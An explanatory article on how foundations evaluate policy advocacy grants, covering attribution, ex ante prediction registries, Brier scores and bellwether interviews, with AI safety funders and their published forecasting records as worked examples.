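# How Philanthropic Funders Evaluate Policy Advocacy, and How AI Safety Funders Have Judged Their Grants

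## What funders want to know about policy influence, and why it is hard to learn

Policy advocacy is work that aims to inform or change government decisions. It includes meetings with legislators and their staff, testimony at hearings, research, coalition building and public campaigns. Charitable foundations fund some of this work and want to know whether their money changed anything. Advocacy evaluation is the practice of trying to find out.

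AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, is one of the newer causes with this problem. Its largest funder, Coefficient Giving, was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Manifund, a platform for charitable grants, estimated that Coefficient Giving donated $409 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected it to donate about $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy ($60 million in 2025) and the Survival and Flourishing Fund ($35 million) are smaller. The Long-Term Future Fund, now called the Transformative AI Fund, is smaller still. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs who have promised part of their wealth to charity. These sums cover technical research as well as policy work.

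A funder can ask whether a new law does any good, and whether advocates and the money behind them helped it pass. Foundations have long experience with the first question. Guthrie, Louie and colleagues (2005), in *The Challenge of Assessing Policy and Advocacy Activities*, pointed to the many studies of American welfare reform as an example. At the time, few foundations had tried to answer the second question.

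### An invented example

The following case is invented. A state legislature passes a law requiring AI developers to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a company will test its models for dangerous capabilities and what it will do if it finds them. A funder had given $1 million to group A, an advocacy organisation, to work for such a law. Group B also campaigned for it. Legislator L, who chairs the relevant committee, sponsored the bill.

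Suppose group A wrote a briefing on what a framework should contain and met L's staff several times. The briefing and the meetings are **outputs**, which the grantee produces and controls. An **outcome** is a change in the behaviour, policy or practice of someone other than the grantee, such as L's decision to sponsor the bill or the legislature's vote on it. Policy influence is a change in what policymakers do, say or consider that an advocate helped bring about. L's sponsorship counts as A's influence only if A played some part in it, and L may have decided to sponsor the bill before A's first meeting.

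Outputs are tempting evidence because they are easy to count. Sheri Brady of the W. K. Kellogg Foundation, interviewed for the Harvard Family Research Project's *Pioneers in the Field*, gave the example of ten legislators attending a briefing, which might be a poor showing for a popular issue but a major win for an obscure one. Devlin-Foltz and Fagen (2012), in *Advocacy Evaluation*, accept that advocates have to keep such counts, but warn that a tally of visits and fact sheets may reveal little about anyone's influence on a policymaker.

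A **theory of change** is a written account of the steps expected to lead from an activity to an outcome, and of the assumptions behind each step. Group A's theory might be that the briefing will convince L's staff that voluntary promises from developers are too weak, the staff will persuade L, L's sponsorship will get the bill through committee, and the full chamber will follow its committee. The second step assumes that L listens to staff on this subject, and the last assumes that the chamber usually defers to its committees, but either assumption could be false.

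The **counterfactual** is what would have happened without the activity or without the grant, and the two can differ. Without group A's campaign, group B might have gotten the law passed alone. Without the $1 million, group A might have found the money elsewhere and run the same campaign, so the grant would have made no difference even if the campaign did.

**Attribution** is a claim about how much of an outcome is due to one actor, compared with what would have happened without that actor. Suppose the bill had a 60 per cent chance of passing with A's campaign and a 50 per cent chance without it, and that the $1 million grant paid for the whole campaign. The grant then raised the chance of passage by ten percentage points, at a cost of $10 million per expected law. If the chance without the campaign was really 58 per cent, the cost was $50 million per expected law. The judgement therefore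 depends on the bill's chance of passing without the campaign, which nobody can observe.

**Contribution** is the weaker claim that A was one of the causes, without claiming that A caused the whole result or a measured share of it. Evaluators of advocacy mostly settle for this, though whether it gives funders enough information is disputed.

### Why advocacy resists evaluation

An evaluator of a job-training scheme can compare people who took the course with similar people who did not. That comparison is not possible in the example, where there is one legislature and it voted once. Guthrie and colleagues write that advocacy has no control group, and that neither grantee nor funder can ever measure what would have happened without a particular group, activity or grant.

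Evaluators can come closest to a comparison by looking at two similar campaigns, but the best-known pair is discouraging. Teles and Schmitt, in the Stanford Social Innovation Review (2011), compared the campaign for American health care reform with the one for cap and trade, a scheme to limit carbon emissions with tradable permits. Both campaigns ran for more than a decade, had ample money, and courted business as well as the public. Congress passed health reform in 2010, but the climate bill never reached the Senate floor. Teles and Schmitt allow that the difference may have been mainly luck. An evaluator who studied only the health campaign would have seen a sound plan, competent execution and a new law, and would have been strongly inclined to credit the plan.

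Credit is also hard to assign because advocates work in coalitions. After a victory, Teles and Schmitt observe, several groups will each claim to have been decisive. Guthrie and colleagues found that even when everyone involved is interviewed, they rarely agree on why a policy turned out as it did. American law adds a complication for funders, because federal rules limit what foundations may do to support lobbying on specific bills, so grantees ask them to pay for research, public education and organising instead. In the example, the $1 million might have paid for the briefing while other donors paid for the lobbying that used it. Guthrie and colleagues therefore often prefer to evaluate a whole campaign rather than the part one foundation funded.

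An advocacy group, unlike a food bank, usually has opponents who want it to fail and who learn from each defeat. Tactics can also lose their effect through overuse. Flooding Congress with phone calls once signalled mass support but became nearly useless once everybody did it. So a tactic's past success is weak evidence that it will succeed again. Elections and recessions also affect results, and a group can do everything within its control well and still lose because the legislature changed hands.

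Because advocacy can take years to show results, an evaluation's findings depend heavily on when it is done. Foundations typically fund in increments of one to three years, but Morariu and Brennan (2009), in *Effective Advocacy Evaluation*, estimate that a major advocacy win may take twenty. In most of those years nothing visible happens, so a campaign that is about to succeed can look much like one that will fail. An early evaluation can also overstate success. The US Tax Reform Act of 1986 looked momentous when it passed, but later Congresses gradually dismantled it.

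Advocates change their plans in the meantime, and good ones do so often. If L lost the chair halfway through the grant, group A would have to find another sponsor or turn to the governor's office, and a funder who measured A against its original milestones would record a failure. Coffman's *What's Different About Evaluating Advocacy and Policy Change* describes these shifts in activities and goals as the most important difference between advocacy and ordinary programmes. But a grantee that may rewrite its goals at any time can hardly fail, and people looking back may not remember that the goals changed.

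Much of the decisive activity happens in private. In spring 2006 Innovation Network, a consultancy that evaluates non-profit work, was following a coalition for US immigration reform when a Senate compromise suddenly created a chance to pass a bill. The evaluators thought it unthinkable to pull the coalition's leaders aside for interviews, so their data had gaps, above all about the coalition's dealings with policymakers. Coffman and Reed's *Unique Methods in Advocacy Evaluation* describes the evaluators' remedy, which was to hold a debriefing soon after each intense period. A debriefing captures the advocates' account of a closed-door conversation but not the policymaker's, and L may have reasons to present the bill as L's own idea.

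Finally, some wins consist of stopping a policy change. Suppose a trade association had drafted an amendment exempting all but the three largest AI developers, and group A had talked L out of accepting it. That might be the most valuable thing A did all year, but the text of the law would not show it. The Harvard Family Research Project's *A User's Guide to Advocacy Evaluation Planning* lists "policy blocking" as a separate goal from policy adoption. To credit A with the block, though, an evaluator also has to show that the amendment had a real chance of passing, which adds a second counterfactual to the first.

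### Three uses of an evaluation

How strong the evidence needs to be depends on how the funder plans to use it. Julia Coffman's user's guide separates two uses, accountability and learning. It treats choosing the next grant mainly as a matter of timing, since a funder may want results before deciding whether to continue. That choice deserves separate treatment, because an evaluation can serve accountability and learning well but be of little help in choosing the next grant.

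To hold a grantee accountable for money already spent, a funder asks whether group A did what it said it would do and whether it can make a credible case that it contributed to the law. The funder can check the first with dated records. For the second, it needs to hear from people outside A, such as L's staff, who were in a position to know and gain nothing from flattering the grantee. Independent evidence matters much more here than a quick answer.

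For learning, nearly the reverse is true. Advocates need to hear what is working while they can still act on it, and Coffman points out that even a six-monthly report may arrive too late. A rough impression that L's staff found the briefing too technical is useful in the week the staff read it. Learning also depends on candour about failure, which is hard to combine with accountability. Tanya Coke, a former programme manager of the U.S. Human Rights Fund whom Morariu and Brennan interviewed, said that many grantees panic at the word "evaluation" because they take it to mean a policy win. Guthrie and colleagues advise funders to put learning ahead of judging, partly so that grantees will speak more frankly. But a funder who also decides on renewals cannot fully remove grantees' incentive to leave out what went wrong.

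To decide on the next grant, a funder has to estimate what more money would do. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger describes the organisation's traditional way of working as "marginalist", meaning that it tries to spread its money so that an additional dollar does about as much good in any of its funds. Even a flawless account of the past is not enough to work out what an additional dollar would do. Group A may have been indispensable to the law but have no good use for a second million, because the law has passed and other donors now want to fund the group. Or A may have lost narrowly through bad luck and still be the best group to back next time.

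Because of this uncertainty, Teles and Schmitt would have funders judge advocates over many years and largely give up judging individual acts of advocacy. Funders would look at how well an organisation reads and adapts to a changing political situation, and at its standing with the people who matter. They would also judge their whole portfolio together, since a few large successes may make up for many failures. This approach is fairly well suited to choosing the next grant but poorly suited to accountability, because a board member who asks what the $1 million achieved is told about the quality of group A's staff. Evaluators of organisations also have to rely on reputation, which is partly based on the same disputed claims of credit.

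### How the field began, and where the four tools fit

Advocacy evaluation developed into a field in the mid-2000s. The California Endowment, a large health foundation, was putting more money into policy work and finding that evaluation methods built for direct services did not suit that work. It commissioned the 2005 study by Guthrie and colleagues, who interviewed 20 evaluation experts and concluded that no method was in widespread use and that there was "not yet a real 'field'". The Atlantic Philanthropies and the Annie E. Casey Foundation began working on the problem at about the same time. In spring 2007 the Harvard Family Research Project, a research group that helped foundations with evaluation, devoted an issue of its periodical to the subject, and Weiss, in *From the Director's Desk*, called the field "burgeoning".

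The American Evaluation Association's conference had one session on advocacy in 2005 and fourteen scheduled for 2009, according to Innovation Network's *A Practical Guide to Advocacy Evaluation*. But of the 211 advocacy organisations that Innovation Network surveyed in 2008, only 25 per cent had ever evaluated their advocacy and 17 per cent had worked with an outside evaluator. *Advocacy and Policy Change Evaluation*, a later handbook by Gardner and Brindis that draws on a 2014 survey of 106 evaluators, still lists attribution and a constantly changing context among the difficulties of evaluating advocacy.

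Advocacy evaluators adapted most of their methods from general evaluation. Four of their tools suit different stages of a grant. Before the work begins, funder and grantee can register the theory of change by making a dated record of what they expect to happen and how likely they think it is. Bellwether interviews, which the Harvard Family Research Project devised for advocacy, ask influential and well-informed people what is on the policy agenda without telling them beforehand which issue the interviewer cares about. Much of their value comes from repeating them, so they belong both before and during the grant. In a study of a ten-year campaign for universal preschool in California, evaluators interviewed 40 such people in 2005 and more than 70 in 2008.

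In outcome harvesting, evaluators collect changes that have already occurred and work backwards to check whether the grantee helped cause them. They can start during the grant and continue after it. In contribution analysis, they build and test a case that the grantee's work was one of the causes. This happens mostly at the end, though it requires a theory of change to test. A funder who first thinks about evaluation on the day L's bill becomes law can still use both methods, but can no longer record an honest prediction or find out what the state's influential people thought about AI before group A began.

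## Writing down the theory of change and its predictions before the grant

Ex ante registration means making a dated record of predictions before a grant begins. Medical researchers do something similar when they enter a trial in a public registry before recruiting patients. The practice has no common form among funders. Some publish their forecasts, some log them in an internal database, and some agree on them in writing with the grantee.

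### What goes into the record

Suppose the funder and group A met before the $1 million changed hands and wrote out four predictions.

| Prediction | Deadline | Probability | Assumption behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A publishes its briefing on safety frameworks | 31 January | 90% | A can hire the experts it needs |
| L introduces a bill requiring frameworks | 31 March | 80% | L listens to staff on this subject |
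| L's bill makes outside auditors check the frameworks, as the briefing proposes | 31 March | 70% | L's staff draft from the briefing |
| The bill becomes law | 31 December | 60% | The chamber defers to its committee |

A stranger should be able to mark each prediction true or false once its deadline has passed. "L becomes a champion of AI safety" fails this test, because two honest people could disagree about it. The funder and grantee should also record what would count as failure, including cases where the bill passes but A's theory was wrong, such as L's staff having a full draft before A's first meeting. They should also record their estimate of the bill's chances without A's campaign, which might be 50 per cent.

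*Applying a Theory of Change Approach to the Evaluation of Comprehensive Community Initiatives*, a late-1990s paper by Connell and Kubisch about large neighbourhood improvement programmes, recommends building the theory backwards from the long-term outcome to the first activities, then checking whether the parties have the resources. People agree easily on distant goals and know what they will do next month, but they have the most trouble saying what should have changed by the halfway point. Connell and Kubisch write that programmes asked what they will be doing in their fifth year commonly say they can't answer until the fourth.

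They also want everyone to agree in advance on how much progress is enough. In their example of a school reform programme, that means deciding what kind of commitment from school officials would justify moving to the next step. Group A would have to decide whether a friendly meeting with L's staff counts as progress, or whether only a request for draft text does.

In AI policy, the hardest step in a theory of change to state is often the last one, from a new law to a safer world. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* (2020) explains that the funder wanted to improve the odds of a good outcome from "transformative AI", meaning software that affects the world's course at least as profoundly as the Industrial Revolution did. But it was unsure which nearer goals would help. For example, tighter regulation in the United States and Europe might reduce the risk of catastrophe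 or increase it by favouring development in countries with lower safety standards.

The post illustrates why this matters to a funder with some arithmetic. A $1 million grant with a 40 per cent chance of producing 100 units of benefit, and otherwise no effect, is worth 40 units on average. If there is also a 20 per cent chance of 100 units of harm, the average falls to 20, so each unit costs twice as much. Open Philanthropy therefore favoured research into which goals to pursue, training for people entering the field, and advice to governments. It also backed advocacy for goals it had come to believe in, such as better methods for gaining high assurance in AI systems. It had no concrete list of such goals, because its expectations were still changing. Saying so was candid, but it leaves little that anyone could now score. A funder in the same position can still register predictions about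 the nearer steps, such as L's bill, and admit that the value of the law is a matter of judgement.

### How a date strengthens a later claim

The same post opens with a success story. In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on nuclear proliferation. Ash Carter and others wrote a report on the control of Soviet weapons and presented it to Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. The senators introduced a bill later that year, and by 2013 the resulting programme had dismantled or eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. Nunn later said the report had an "astounding effect". But a footnote quotes a book by Carter and William Perry, who recalled that the senators and their staff were already working on a similar scheme.

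The report may still have mattered a great deal, but anyone weighing its influence has to rely largely on what the participants said years later. A note from the week before the briefing, stating what the senators already planned and what the foundations expected to change, would be better evidence. Connell and Kubisch observe that evaluators and participants are both good at constructing "compelling tales" afterwards about why something did or did not happen. Such tales are harder to prove wrong than a theory stated in advance.

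A dated prediction also limits selective reporting. Suppose A's briefing makes ten proposals, and each independently has a 10 per cent chance of appearing in L's bill even if nobody on L's staff reads the briefing. The chance that at least one appears is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. If A waits for the bill before pointing to a match, the match is weak evidence of influence, since something would probably have matched anyway. If A had named one proposal beforehand, the chance of a coincidental match would be only 10 per cent.

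Ultra Philanthropy, which advises major donors, saw a report to one of its clients in which a grantee presented its 20 policy recommendations as a success. The grantee admitted only when pressed that policymakers had implemented just a fifth of them, either fully or partly. If the client had asked for a prediction about implementation before the grant, the grantee would have had to report that figure.

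Scientists call the equivalent practice preregistration. It began with experiments and statistical tests, but some qualitative researchers now do it too. They record their question, whom they plan to interview and what they expect to find, and add dated notes when the plan changes. Such a study often doesn't test a single hypothesis, so preregistration mainly helps readers see which ideas came before the interviews and which came after. Evaluators of advocacy also work mostly from interviews and documents, and they need a similar record.

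Connell and Kubisch go further and treat a series of correct predictions as evidence of impact. They would accept that a programme worked if a plausible theory was set out in advance, the activities were carried out at the expected level, the changes were as large as predicted, and no obvious outside change could explain the whole sequence. They concede that this would probably not satisfy the most sceptical researchers, but argue that a large change needs a less rigorous comparison than a small one.

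This reasoning is weaker for advocacy, where outside shifts are routine and there is no equivalent of a neighbourhood's decades of history to compare with. Group B, campaigning for the same law as group A, would have predicted much the same events. Weitzman and Silver, in *Facing the Challenge of Evaluating a Complex, Multi-Site Initiative*, note that some researchers doubt whether the theory-of-change approach can deal with rival explanations at all. The most useful predictions therefore follow from A's theory but not from B's. If only A's briefing proposed outside auditors, the law's auditor clause is a much better test of A's influence than the law's passage.

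### Scoring the predictions

The usual measure of accuracy for yes-or-no predictions is the Brier score. For each prediction, the scorer takes the stated probability p, subtracts the outcome y (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not) and squares the difference. The score is the average over all n predictions:

Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A perfect forecaster scores 0, and a forecaster who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. Saying 50 per cent every time gives 0.25. Suppose A publishes its briefing, L introduces the bill and the bill becomes law, but L leaves out the auditors:

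| Prediction | Stated | Outcome | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.01 |
| L's bill | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Auditor clause | 0.7 | 0 | 0.49 |
| Law | 0.6 | 1 | 0.16 |

The errors add up to 0.70, and dividing by four gives a score of 0.175. Most of that comes from the one confident miss, on the auditor clause. A forecast of 50 per cent there would have lowered the score to 0.115.

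Three of the four predictions came true and the score is better than 0.25, but the failed prediction was the one that would have shown A's influence. Based on the record, L's staff may not have drafted from the briefing, so A will have to look harder for evidence that it helped. Four predictions are also far too few to judge a forecaster.

The Brier score also measures the forecaster's accuracy, not the grantee's success. A group that gives each of its bills a 10 per cent chance and loses them all scores an excellent 0.01, so a funder needs to look at the outcomes as well as the score.

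### The forecasting records of two funders

Open Philanthropy has published an unusually detailed review of its grant forecasts, *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022), which covers predictions from all its causes, from animal welfare to AI. When staff recommend a grant, their write-up has an optional section for predictions, each with a probability and a date. The funder copies approved entries into its database, and the staff member who made them later scores them, usually when the grant comes up for renewal. One entry gave a 70 per cent chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80 per cent chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant, an outcome the forecaster could influence.

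By March 2022 staff had made 2,850 predictions, of which 1,345 had come due and 743 had a verdict of true or false. The average Brier score was 0.217, modestly better than the 0.250 for always saying 50 per cent. Grouping Prieto's figures into wider bands gives this picture:

| Stated probability | Predictions scored | Came true | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 86 | 15 | 17% |
| Over 20% to 40% | 133 | 44 | 33% |
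| Over 40% to 60% | 251 | 133 | 53% |
| Over 60% to 80% | 224 | 151 | 67% |
| Over 80% to 90% | 41 | 34 | 83% |
| Over 90% | 8 | 5 | 63% |

Events happened about as often as the staff's stated probabilities implied, except in the top band, where the staff were overconfident. That band has only eight predictions, but bad luck is an unlikely explanation. If each event had an independent 95 per cent chance, three or more misses in eight would occur less than 1 per cent of the time.

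The Brier score can hide the difference between a forecaster who knows a lot and one who is merely cautious. In *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), a talk from the same month as the review, Prieto split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty = 0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events happened, so 0.004 is very good. Resolution measures how well the forecaster separated likely events from unlikely ones. Uncertainty depends only on the share of predictions that came true, here about half, and equals the score a forecaster would get by giving that share as the probability every time. With perfect foresight, resolution would have been 0.250, so Open Philanthropy's 0.037 is about 15 per cent of the maximum. A third of the scored predictions were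 in the band around 50 per cent, which is little help to a decision-maker.

Prieto's colleague Luke Muehlhauser suggested that this was because people can become well calibrated just by reflecting on how little they know, but resolution takes research into the particular question, and staff produced most of these forecasts in seconds or minutes. For comparison, untrained first-year volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21 on the same scale, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. Both groups answered different questions and could update their forecasts, so the comparison is rough. A funder with Open Philanthropy's record could expect events its staff gave a 70 per cent chance to happen about 70 per cent of the time, but such forecasts would only slightly help it identify which grants would succeed.

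The forecasters were well calibrated, but they scored themselves. Staff chose what to predict and later decided whether an ambiguous result counted as true. Prieto warns that they may have favoured easy questions or generous readings without realising it. Someone who wants a grant approved also has a reason to sound confident when making the forecast. Only 55 per cent of the predictions that had come due were included in the score. Another 487 had not yet been scored, mostly because they belonged to active grants, and staff had set aside 115 more because the wording was too vague or checking would have taken too long. We don't know whether including these predictions would have raised or lowered the score.

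In the talk, Prieto objected to the obvious remedy of bringing in outsiders, because many predictions are confidential or too detailed for them to follow, and because an outsider chasing scores might damage relations with grantees. Prieto also admitted to being "very scared of Goodhart's Law", the tendency of a measure to become less useful once people aim at it. Accuracy did not seem to be improving with time. The score also gives every prediction equal weight, so a prediction that a grantee will hire an analyst on schedule counts as much as a prediction that a law will pass.

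These figures appear to be the latest available. Tereick (2024), in *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, wrote that the funder's internal forecasting work would be "less public" than its grants to forecasting projects, with occasional reports like Prieto's. In 2026 Coefficient Giving still said its grantmakers often make probabilistic predictions to test and refine their judgement, but it gave no newer score.

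GiveWell, which recommends grants mainly in global health, found a similar pattern. *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) covers 660 forecasts from 2021 to 2023, of which 198 had results. Events that staff thought unlikely happened slightly more often than forecast, and those they thought likely happened slightly less often. Forecasts between 10 and 20 per cent averaged 17 per cent, but 25 per cent of those events occurred. Open Philanthropy's figure for the same band was 24 per cent. GiveWell called its overall score reasonable but published no Brier score, so its accuracy can't be compared exactly with Open Philanthropy's.

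In January 2022, GiveWell gave a 60 per cent chance that its estimate of a water programme's cost-effectiveness would reach a certain level by April 2023. When April 2023 came, staff did not have enough new data to update the estimate. GiveWell concluded that it and its grantees were often too optimistic about timing. Legislation can be delayed too, so funders who forecast a bill's passage should specify whether passage a month late counts as a miss.

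Anyone can see whether a bill has passed, which gives policy predictions an advantage over most of those in the two reviews. Outsiders can therefore help make the predictions as well as score them. In March 2025 GiveWell (2025) collected forecasts about US aid funding from its own researchers, 11 outside experts, 25 professional forecasters and contributors on Metaculus. An advocacy funder could do the same for the public steps in a campaign and leave to its own staff only the private ones, such as what L's staff thought of a briefing.

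### Putting odds on named bills

Ultra Philanthropy, which sells monitoring advice to donors, worked with a climate advocacy group in 2025 on a plan made up almost entirely of public outcomes. The group attached a probability to each:

| Goal | Probability |
|---|---|
| Protect the credit subsidy of the US Energy Department's Loan Programs Office, and other department funding | 25% |
| Keep advanced geothermal and nuclear power eligible for a tax credit until at least 2029, with workable restrictions on foreign entities | 60% |
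| Pass the PROVE IT Act, on emissions intensity, in the 2025–26 Congress | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a reworked carbon border adjustment in the 2027–28 Congress | House 20%, Senate 25% |
| Pass an Energy Act with meaningful regulatory reform in 2027 | House 15%, Senate 30% |
| Pass such an Energy Act in 2029 | House 20%, Senate 30% |
| Pass a bipartisan permitting reform bill, slim or full, in the 2025–26 Congress | 65% |
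| If that fails, lay the groundwork for passing one in the next Congress | 75%, if Democrats control the House |

The group named bills, chambers and Congresses in its goals, and admitted that most of them would probably fail. It could instead have promised 50 meetings with lawmakers, which it was sure to achieve. Ultra Philanthropy uses the probabilities to spot targets that are unrealistic or too easy. A fundraiser's milestone looks less impressive once the programme staff give it a 10 per cent chance, and a goal with a 95 per cent chance may be too safe to be worth funding. Because the firm expects some goals to fail, it cares more about whether the probabilities prove accurate than about how many goals succeed.

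Some entries will be hard to score because people can disagree about what counts as "meaningful" reform or "groundwork". The plan also gives separate odds for the House and Senate, but a bill needs both chambers, so it should have stated the odds of enactment, which a funder most wants to know. If the two votes on the PROVE IT Act were independent, the chance of winning both would be 0.20 × 0.30, or 6 per cent. If the House would pass the bill only when the Senate did, the chance would be 20 per cent.

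A larger gap is that the plan gives the probability of each event but not the probability that it would happen without the group. Suppose permitting reform passes. The group's 65 per cent was then a decent forecast, but many others wanted the bill, and its chances without this group might have been 64 per cent. The plan lets a donor see whether the work "moved the ball down the field", in Ultra Philanthropy's phrase, but not how much of that progress was due to the group.

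The firm estimates that a project needs about half a day a year to complete and track such a plan. That seems plausible for one funder and a short list of bills, but the time multiplies when several funders each negotiate their own indicators. Shared indicators would reduce that time and make it harder for a grantee to show each funder a different set of successes.

Longview Philanthropy advises donors on AI safety, among other causes. Its *Grantmaking* says that the written report to donors includes quantitative predictions of key outcomes, the strongest case against the grant and a plan for monitoring it. At later check-ins, staff ask how the grant has performed compared with what they expected and whether they would make it again.

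*Evaluation report* (Townsend, 2023), a review of Longview's grantmaking conducted for Giving What We Can, a group that helps donors choose where to give, found the practice less consistent. Forecasts were then an optional part of an investigation, and Longview verified them only when it renewed a grant. This leaves out many of the grants that went badly, so the resulting record will tend to overstate the funder's success. In one older case, Longview had made concrete forecasts but had not fully checked them. Townsend checked them using public information and found that the grantee had performed at or above expectations. Giving What We Can had initiated the Longview fund under review, a conflict of interest that the report discloses.

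### Forecasting with and without the money

FutureSearch, a company that sells an AI forecasting tool, has tried to supply the number missing from the climate plan. In August 2026 it published forecasts for 18 AI safety proposals seeking donations. FutureSearch's *Forecasting the outcomes of philanthropic grants* gives three probabilities for each proposal, based on whether the donor gives nothing, part of the request or the full amount. An AI system made the forecasts by searching the web and didn't contact any of the applicants. Forecasting all 54 scenarios cost $57.

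Impact is hard to measure, so FutureSearch asked about uptake instead, meaning whether some named outsider would take a publicly documented action that required commitment, based on the project's new work, by 31 December 2028. For ControlAI, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, the test was whether its public campaign statements would list 250 sitting parliamentarians from the European Parliament or from G7 countries other than the United States. The forecast was 39 per cent with no gift, 54 per cent with $250,000 and 70 per cent with the full $1 million. For PauseAI US, which wants a halt to the development of the most advanced AI, the test was whether ten sitting members of Congress would sign its public letter. The forecast rose from 7 to 15 per cent with $450,000.

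The zero-dollar case assumes only that this donor gives nothing, and other funders may step in. The gap between the two forecasts therefore estimates the effect of the grant, which may be much smaller than the effect of the organisation's work. For example, FutureSearch forecast a 78 per cent chance that journalism supported by the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism would be cited in two official government proceedings if the donor gave nothing, and an 81 per cent chance if the donor gave the $171,000 Tarbell wanted. A donor could think highly of Tarbell's work and still conclude that this outcome hardly depended on the gift.

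These forecasts resolve at the end of 2028, but even then nobody will be able to score the gap between the two probabilities for any one proposal. A donor either gives ControlAI the $1 million or does not, so only one of the probabilities can be checked against what happened. Across many proposals, a scorer could check whether the forecasts for funded groups and for unfunded groups were each calibrated. Good calibration would support the gaps indirectly, but funders pick the groups they believe in, so the funded and unfunded groups would differ in more than money.

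The size of the errors is also a concern. FutureSearch ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose AI agent, on three of the same proposals. Claude Code put ControlAI's chances without a gift at 55 per cent, compared with 39 per cent from FutureSearch's tool. FutureSearch attributes the difference to Claude Code accepting ControlAI's own count of its supporters. For the GPAI Policy Lab, which works on technical methods for verifying how AI models are trained, Claude Code's estimate was 28 per cent and the tool's was 11, but in this case Claude Code had found favourable evidence that the tool missed. These differences of 16 and 17 points are larger than the 13-point median gain from full funding across the 18 proposals. FutureSearch says that its forecaster outperforms leading off-the-shelf agents on thousands of other questions, but it has an interest in the comparison and ends its case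 study with an invitation to try the tool.

Uptake also differs from influence on policy. A parliamentarian who signs a statement has taken a public position, which is an outcome, but may never vote on the subject. FutureSearch also warns against ranking the groups by their gains, because the outcomes vary so much in difficulty and importance. Still, a donor who disagrees with the 39 or the 70 per cent now has a specific figure, with a date attached, to dispute.

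### When advocates change their plans

The main objection to writing down a theory and predictions before the grant is that good advocates change course, as A would have to if L lost the committee chair in June. Doing it too early can also do harm in a coalition. Connell and Kubisch cite other evaluators who warn that strictly requiring a theory at the outset can discourage participation and stifle a programme that needs to evolve.

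Funder and grantee can meet this objection by dating and logging each revision. Connell and Kubisch themselves describe the first theory as a map of mostly uncharted territory, which the programme will have to redraw as it goes. In June, A would add an entry stating that L has lost the chair, that A will now work through the governor's office, and that the chance of a law by December has fallen from 60 to 20 per cent. The old predictions would stay in the record. Forecasting platforms already score changing forecasts by averaging over time. If A held 60 per cent for half the year and 20 per cent for the other half, and no law passed, its score would be (0.36 + 0.04) / 2, or 0.20. Keeping the original forecast all year would have given a worse score of 0.36, so A gains by admitting promptly that its prospects have worsened.

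A plan can allow for some changes from the start. The climate group, for example, made its forecast for the next Congress conditional on Democrats winning the House. If the condition isn't met, the scorer does not score the prediction.

Logging only works if the entries come before the results. An entry written the day after a bill dies, saying that A had already shifted its attention elsewhere, is no more useful than any other explanation given in hindsight. Plans change fastest in the busiest weeks of a campaign, when nobody has time to update a log, so a short message to the funder would be enough if it gives the change, the reason and the new probability.

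The reply does not help with opportunities that nobody foresaw. If a scandal at an AI company makes the governor want a law, and A has a draft ready, A may achieve more in two weeks than in the rest of the grant without having predicted any of it. An evaluator then has to start from the result and work backwards. But the objection is much stronger against fixed milestones than against dated predictions. A funder who reads a log of revisions learns how quickly the group noticed that its plan was failing and what it did next, which is close to what Teles and Schmitt want funders to look at.

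## Bellwether interviews as a measure of the policy agenda

The predictions in group A's record concern events such as a bill or a vote. Well before any of these events, a campaign has to get busy people to think about its issue. The Harvard Family Research Project used bellwether interviews to find out whether the universal preschool campaign that the David and Lucile Packard Foundation was funding in California had done this. The project reasoned that lawmakers seriously consider only a short list of issues at a time, so advocates first have to get theirs onto the list.

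### How the interviews work

The evaluator first chooses which types of people to interview. In California, the six types were policymakers, advocates, academics and think-tank staff, journalists, business representatives, and funders. None of the people interviewed had Packard funding. Experts on the subject then nominate individuals, seeking a mix of political parties and regions. A bellwether's job must require following many policy issues.

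Coffman and Reed want at least half the sample to have no special connection to the issue. For the invented framework law, a sample of 20 might include the chair of the transport committee, a statehouse reporter and the head of the chamber of commerce, as well as people who work on technology. A technology specialist would probably bring up AI safety even without a campaign. If the transport chair brings it up, the issue has spread beyond the people who work on it.

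The invitation describes the interview's topics in general terms and doesn't name the policy the evaluator is interested in. The interviewer first asks which three issues are at the top of the state's agenda. The interviewer names the policy only later, then asks how familiar the person is with it, who its main advocates and opponents are, whether the state should adopt it soon, and how likely adoption is within five years.

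Afterwards the evaluator codes the answers, recording whether the bellwether raised the issue unprompted, how much they knew about it, how far they expect it to advance and whether they repeated the advocates' arguments. The evaluator should write the coding rules before the first interview. An evaluator who decides only after hearing the answers whether "regulating tech companies" counts as a mention of AI safety could easily shift the total by two or three. It also helps if two people code the transcripts separately, without knowing which round each came from.

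In interviews before the grant, bellwethers' answers about likelihood also provide an outside estimate of the bill's chances to compare with group A's own estimate of 60 per cent. However, bellwethers will already have allowed for whatever campaigning they expect.

### Why the evaluator hides the subject

If the invitation tells the transport chair that the interview is about AI safety, an aide may prepare notes on the subject for the chair to read beforehand. The chair may then list AI safety among the top three issues only because the invitation mentioned it. People who guess the subject may also name it out of politeness, or because they suspect that a funder is listening. Both effects make the issue look more prominent than it is.

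Not telling bellwethers which policy the interview is about reduces bias only in the answers they give before the interviewer names it. After that, a bellwether who has barely heard of safety frameworks may still claim to know them fairly well, so unprompted mentions deserve the most weight.

In practice the concealment is partial. The Californian interviewees knew that the conversation would be about education policy for children, and the name of the organisation calling them, the Harvard Family Research Project, was another hint. The interviewers tried to offset this by asking first about policy in general, "not just issues related to children". The hints probably still inflated mentions of preschool in any one round, but would matter less for the change between rounds if the invitation stayed the same.

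Repeating the interviews causes a harder problem, because anyone who took part in the first round knows what the evaluator is interested in and can guess the subject of the second. Interviewing new people avoids this, but then the evaluator is comparing answers from different people.

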